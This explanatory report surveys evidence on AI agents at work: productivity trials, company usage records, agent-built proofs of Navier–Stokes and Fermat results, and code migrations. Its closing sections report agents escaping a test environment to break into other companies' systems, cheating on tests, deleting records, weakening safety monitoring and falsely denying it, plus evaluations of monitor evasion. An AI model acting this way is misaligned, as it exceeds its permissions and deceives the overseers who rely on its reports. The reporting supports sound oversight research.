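Many of the first trials tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The job was small and started from scratch, unlike most paid programming. In later field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic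 Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain went mostly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable.

The best-known trials of office work date from 2023 and tested chatbots that could not act on their own. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders marked their work about 18% higher. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The researchers called this uneven boundary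 between what the model could and could not do well the "jagged technological frontier".

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In 2025 METR tested the kind of programmer who had gained least from Copilot. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The trial worked like this:

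1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average.
2. The developer estimated how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. The developer did the task and recorded the time, for $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

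In a trial by METR (2026), developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting the ones they kept. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could tell them little. Someone new to the code might have saved time with the same tools, and the models tested are now well over a year old. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed matters more today, because many claims about newer models rest on what users report.

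### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
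| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable for another reason. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

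Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI saves 10% on them. The developer also has two tasks like the participant's, which take 20 hours each without AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 18. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to measure how long either took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

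Every redesign METR has considered has a drawback. It could randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but the trial would be less realistic.

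*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that most controlled experiments find that programmers work faster with AI, while a few find no significant difference or find that programmers spend a lot of time checking its output. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity across the literature, although a typical study uses only five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim about all settings.

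### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

Companies also keep records of the work their staff give to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its research organisation in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

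For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent, rather than experts, classify task outcomes, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If researchers often abandon failed work without comment, excluding the uncertain cases would inflate the success rate. The September data also showed that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

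OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People learn which jobs suit an agent, and this would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. They also try harder jobs as models improve, which would lower it.

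Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table covers 1 August to 18 October. It combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may include narrower ones.

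| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Code that runs models for millions of users has to be correct and fast within a large existing system, and some faults appear only under heavy load. That probably explains part of the difference between the two rows, though their tasks may also differ in length.

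The researchers clearly want these tools. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though the trade was hypothetical. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The success rates don't account for the time spent checking and correcting work, so they can't show how much time the researchers saved.

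### Why the figures may not apply elsewhere

OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they work at the company that builds the agents, and few employers would pay $2,400 a day for each person's use. On an average day, more than two-thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at some point. Much of their work is programming, where a test can often show quickly whether the result is right, but an accountant or a lawyer may need almost as long to check a document as to write it.

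*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The number of active users still grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers.

The figures could also understate how often agents would succeed on routine work at an ordinary firm, because research at a leading AI company is harder than most programming. OpenAI chose which figures to publish, though it did include the 25%.

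### How long agents work alone

Records of use can show how much independence people give agents, which trials rarely measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it.

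The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. These long turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to ordinary work.

The longest turns had grown steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. It compares the 45-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures human working time. People may also be sensibly cautious in keeping turns short. If an agent fails at half of its longer jobs, they lose little by stopping it early to check its work.

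New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct Claude or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of cases.

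On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had found that explanations from a simulated user made agents much more reliable, so asking is useful if the questions are good. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

Its wider sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' software suggests that few agents ran entirely alone. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Claude made these judgments and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the real share of calls involving a person is probably below 73%. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

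By August 2026, Anthropic had far too many agents working internally for people to watch. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitoring program checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. These counts don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

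### More output and faster work

Companies often judge AI tools by how much code their engineers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a customer-support software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into its software) per engineer. Engineers can raise that number by writing more useful code, but also by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Someone has to review every request, and according to the paper, reviewers can't keep up with the code AI writes.

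Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), one of the researchers behind METR's time horizon, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. For example, if each doubling of code raised research output by 40%, eight times the code would produce about 2.7 times the research. In all of Kwa's own models, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold, assuming the code is as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

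Staff estimates are much higher. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and the company as a whole may not speed up as much as individual employees do.

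METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of benchmarks, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

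### Comparison with test scores

OpenAI's two success rates for each month allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. The lower half of the table shows the result of fitting METR's curve to these rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
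| Implied 50% horizon | about 54 minutes | about 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, about as fast as METR's tests would predict. That rate is within the range of METR's estimates for the periods since 2019 and since 2023, but slower than its estimate for the period since 2024. In the workplace evidence, as in METR's and Epoch AI's tests, agents do worse on work that calls for judgment.

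These horizons are far shorter than in the tests, where METR put the best model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in March. The 80% horizon hardly moved, so most of the improvement came on long tasks that agents used to fail almost every time. These 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from two points, but Naam reaches a similar figure, 16 minutes, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools. Google's records give an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Naam calculates that forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, and concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong.

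Part of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of the time, which would leave a gap of three or four times. Real requests are also vaguer than test instructions. In addition, OpenAI counts any human intervention against the agent, so if a researcher changes the plan halfway through, the task is not an unaided success even if the agent would have finished it.

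## Individual cases: notable successes and recorded failures

In September 2026, a team of agents running an unreleased OpenAI model settled a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. Case reports like this one show that AI systems can do something, or that they once failed at it, but not how often they succeed or fail, because ordinary failures rarely make the news. If a company gives its agents 40 ambitious projects and announces only the two that worked, readers can't tell that the success rate was 5%.

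Four questions help in reading a case:

- **Who chose it?** Most success stories come from the company that sells the model. Most failures become public only if the company notices them and decides to report them.
- **How much did people help?** They may have picked the problem, suggested the method or stepped in when the agents got stuck. In 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to make this visible by labelling every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that even this leaves it unclear how to credit whoever wrote the prompts and corrected the output.
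- **How many attempts failed?** One success in three tries is very different from one in a thousand, unless failures cost nothing.
- **Can anyone verify the result?** A program can check some mathematical proofs completely. Most other work has no such check.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, treating it as a continuous substance rather than separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing reality at that point. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, makes a singularity harder to produce because it smooths the motion.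 In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one settles it. A and B state that the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D state that it can break down when a smooth outside force does act. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D, which it describes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, getting thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The problem doesn't allow an infinitely strong force, which would be an easy way to get infinite speed. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity therefore have to grow enormous and cancel almost exactly, so that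 the force left over is smooth.

OpenAI's account of how the agents got there goes roughly like this:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones and a few other hard problems. Separate groups of agents got different versions of each problem.
2. They also gave the agents some easier problems. One asked the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the version with no outside force in about 50 hours.
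3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

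The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million. The internal model may cost more or less to run, but OpenAI also put the cost in the millions.

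People did not supply the proof, but they steered the search by deciding which problems should get more agents and when groups should share ideas. The failures are harder to count. According to Quanta Magazine, six Millennium problems were still open. OpenAI announced a full solution to one of them, but the other five did not get the same effort because staff had moved their agents away.

### What the computer checked

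The proof is 166 pages long. In early September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it by hand. Mathematicians were still confident in it because Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, had accepted it. The computer checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms or from something already proved, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it and how readable it is.

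One of the two remaining weak points is the statement of the theorem. If the formal version differs from what mathematicians meant, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, which is far less work than reading 166 pages.

Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let the security company "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean had two ways of running a small piece of code, and the first concluded that a certain piece of text was empty while the second concluded that it wasn't. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report, and the rest within five days. A proof that uses the second way of running code has to declare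 an extra axiom, so a reader can rule out this trick by checking which axioms a proof depends on.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. On 20 November, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, listed three new results in order of how well "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao, 2026). The first was a proof by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The proof is human-readable and has also been checked in Lean. The second was Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same for Navier–Stokes, and the third was the generalised Riemann hypothesis. AI did much of the work on both fluid results. The Navier–Stokes result also means that some of the agents OpenAI had assigned to versions A and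 B of the Navier–Stokes problem were probably trying to prove something false.

### The dispute over credit

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had the idea of using the outside force to break the equations. According to Scientific American, others had often overlooked this force. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force.

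The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about the pair. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning which method they were using, and Scientific American reports that the company denied it. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It acknowledges that they reached the forced Euler result first and does not intend to claim the prize. It also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

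Outsiders can't settle this, because they can't inspect the model's training data and a Lean check does not show where an idea came from. Version C mentions an outside force, so an agent given that version would not need a tip to consider using one. But a rumour that somebody has solved a problem is valuable even without details, because a company can use it to decide where to spend millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the more practical question of whether other scientists can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

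The history also affects how much the case shows about AI. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University told reporters that the agents were following a programme that mathematicians had been developing for many years, according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said AI systems still weren't making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. But most mathematicians also work on finishing difficult programmes that others started, so the objection narrows the claim about AI more than it undermines it.

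A smaller result, about the gaps between prime numbers, raises the same question of how much people contributed. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra "helped" lower it to 186. OpenAI also published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, which give more information about Astra's contribution.

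OpenAI has released more than 350 findings. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao fears companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models, while young mathematicians may lose years of work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it. The correct version, published in 1995, is 129 pages long.

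Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that Lean can check it. This takes a lot of work because published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious and rely on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has put into Lean. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which he expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalisation that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

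In November the company reported a second run, described by Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | First formalisation | Second formalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
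| Length | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work | An ordinary database and version control |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions about priorities | None, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the second run's output would have cost about $80,000. Input tokens, which agents use heavily as they reread their own work, would add to the cost.

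In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Switching to the Prove2Me platform fixed this. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, reports that it keeps every statement in one tree and tracks which theorems depend on which. An agent can therefore look up what still needs proving and what it is allowed to use.

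In the second run, the agents had to organise themselves. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and appointed one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), gives the sequence of events:

1. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five tables in the database for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work.
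2. It assigned each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three.
3. The lead set aside 47 statements that helpers thought too hard for the time available, and moved almost everyone to the other ten. The agents proved all ten in about 70 minutes.
4. They returned to the hard ones. Helpers increasingly created subtasks and claimed them without waiting for the lead.
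5. The last big obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep.
6. They finished it after 28.4 hours. Lean accepted the full proof 18 minutes later.

The second team had a large head start. It received the 60 statements, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The agents therefore didn't have to choose good intermediate statements, which is a big part of planning a proof. The first proof had also been public since September, so the model may have seen parts of it in training, though the second proof can't be a straight copy because it is one-seventh as long.

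More than half of Anthropic's earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. On a separate Fermat test, Fable 5.2 scored only 35% with the largest team, up from 21% for the best earlier Claude model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Neither run produced new mathematics. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn a great deal from the first result about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He expects the same techniques to find errors in published proofs and to make AI-written ones much easier to check.

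### Why checking makes large teams useful

Lean checks proofs automatically, whereas someone would have to read the reports if a thousand agents each wrote one. Every piece of the Fermat proof had to pass Lean's check before other agents could rely on it, so a mistake wasted little beyond the time of the agent that made it. This mostly prevents the compounding of small errors that makes long chains of unchecked steps so fragile.

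Reliable checking also makes rare successes valuable. If each of 750 agents has an independent 1% chance of proving a difficult statement, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>750</sup>, or more than 99.9%, and Lean can identify the correct proof with no risk of accepting a false one. Agents running the same model tend to fail in the same way, so the real figure would be lower. The Fermat team got further by dividing the theorem into pieces that were each much easier to prove.

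This works only if the job splits into parts that can be checked separately. Mathematics is unusually good for this because others need only a theorem's statement to use it. The size of the team matters less. Anthropic's researchers also took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

### An operating system and two code migrations

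Agents can check software in a weaker way, by running it and seeing what happens. Fable 5.2's subagents wrote a prototype operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder, and also tested and reviewed the code. According to Mediasat, the system has file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that it has Claude built in.

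Getting an operating system to start is a demanding test because its parts must work together, and a mistake in the code that manages memory can stop everything else from running. But a system that starts may still lose files after a power cut or be open to attack, and it would have to run on many kinds of computer before most people could use it. Students and hobbyists have also published the source code of many small operating systems, so the model had many examples to learn from. I think this is good evidence that agents can coordinate on a large program for a week, but weak evidence about the quality of the result.

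Agents can check their work better in migrations, where programmers move working software to another language or framework while keeping its behaviour the same. The agents can send the old and new versions the same input and compare the outputs. Most of the work also splits into many similar pieces that agents can do in parallel.

Fable 5.2 helped move a critical production service, one of Anthropic's test cases, from Python to Rust, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. The new version starts about 26 times faster, though much of that gain probably comes from Rust being compiled in advance, not from a clever translation. It is more impressive that the result was good enough to replace software people depend on. The word "helped" does not specify how much of the work engineers did.

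In June, Anthropic described a larger example at the payments company Stripe, where Fable 5 carried out a migration in a codebase of 50 million lines of Ruby. That is the size of the whole codebase, not the amount of code the model changed. Comparing the new program with the old one finds only the differences that the chosen inputs bring out, so a rare input can still go wrong months later.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

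The best-documented failure happened in July 2026, when several models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on it in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), also lists the cloud-computing company Modal among those affected. According to the entry, no agents left OpenAI's network, so they presumably kept running on OpenAI's machines while they gained access to other companies' systems.

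OpenAI's report described more than one break-in. Agents had got into parts of the company's own systems to cheat on tests or to gain more freedom of movement, according to Shepparton News. In at least one case they shared information on how to do it. Others cheated on tests unrelated to security, including one with a spreadsheet, and some deleted or altered records of their actions. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded faster to early signs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own systems had also exceeded their limits.

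By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one, from June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay probably damaged trust more than the breach did, because the government couldn't warn people or check its records until it knew.

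On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence, with the agent trying too hard to finish its job, but it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial matters whatever the cause, because people supervising agents often rely on the agents' own reports of their work.

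Nineteen cases are very few beside the millions of tasks that agents do, but they include only the misbehaviour that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. According to CTech, OpenAI discussed another incident, involving a wiki, only after Reuters had reported it. The company has since said that its disclosure practices need to expand.

Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference could mean that Claude misbehaves more, or only that Anthropic's reports are more detailed. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

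### Tests built in response

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible security task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, both without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. The company published other safety results in the same launch announcement:

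| Test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking something outside the permitted target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Trying to get round a refusal by the system that reviews its actions | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Unsafe outcomes in computer use | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with that review system switched on | 4.3% | 1.8% |

For the computer-use test, OpenAI chose tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, so 2.4% is not an estimate of how often things go wrong in everyday use. It also tested Claude models in the same basic harness, and Claude Fable 5.1 had unsafe outcomes 9.5% of the time. The review system alone cut Sol's rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, most of the way to Astra's, so a company still using an older model can get much of the benefit by having something check the agent's actions before they take effect.

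A model that misbehaves in none of 300 trials could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 1%. At that rate, about 300 of the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's internal platform in August would have misbehaved.

The tests also cover only the failures their designers thought of. The first test has a clear boundary, which the model either respects or crosses. A model could score perfectly on it and still read its instructions too broadly, as agents did in the October cases. Those cases became public after Astra's scores did.

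Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better, but the suspicion can also make them too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that when the company Andon Labs had Fable 5.2 run a simulated vending business, the model took supplier collapses and customer complaints for traps, ran the business timidly and did badly.

OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. Astra needs fewer written steps and, on simple tasks, has more control over what it writes, though it still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need. Astra stayed within its limits much more often than Sol in these tests, but if it does cross one, a monitor that reads its reasoning is less likely to detect it.
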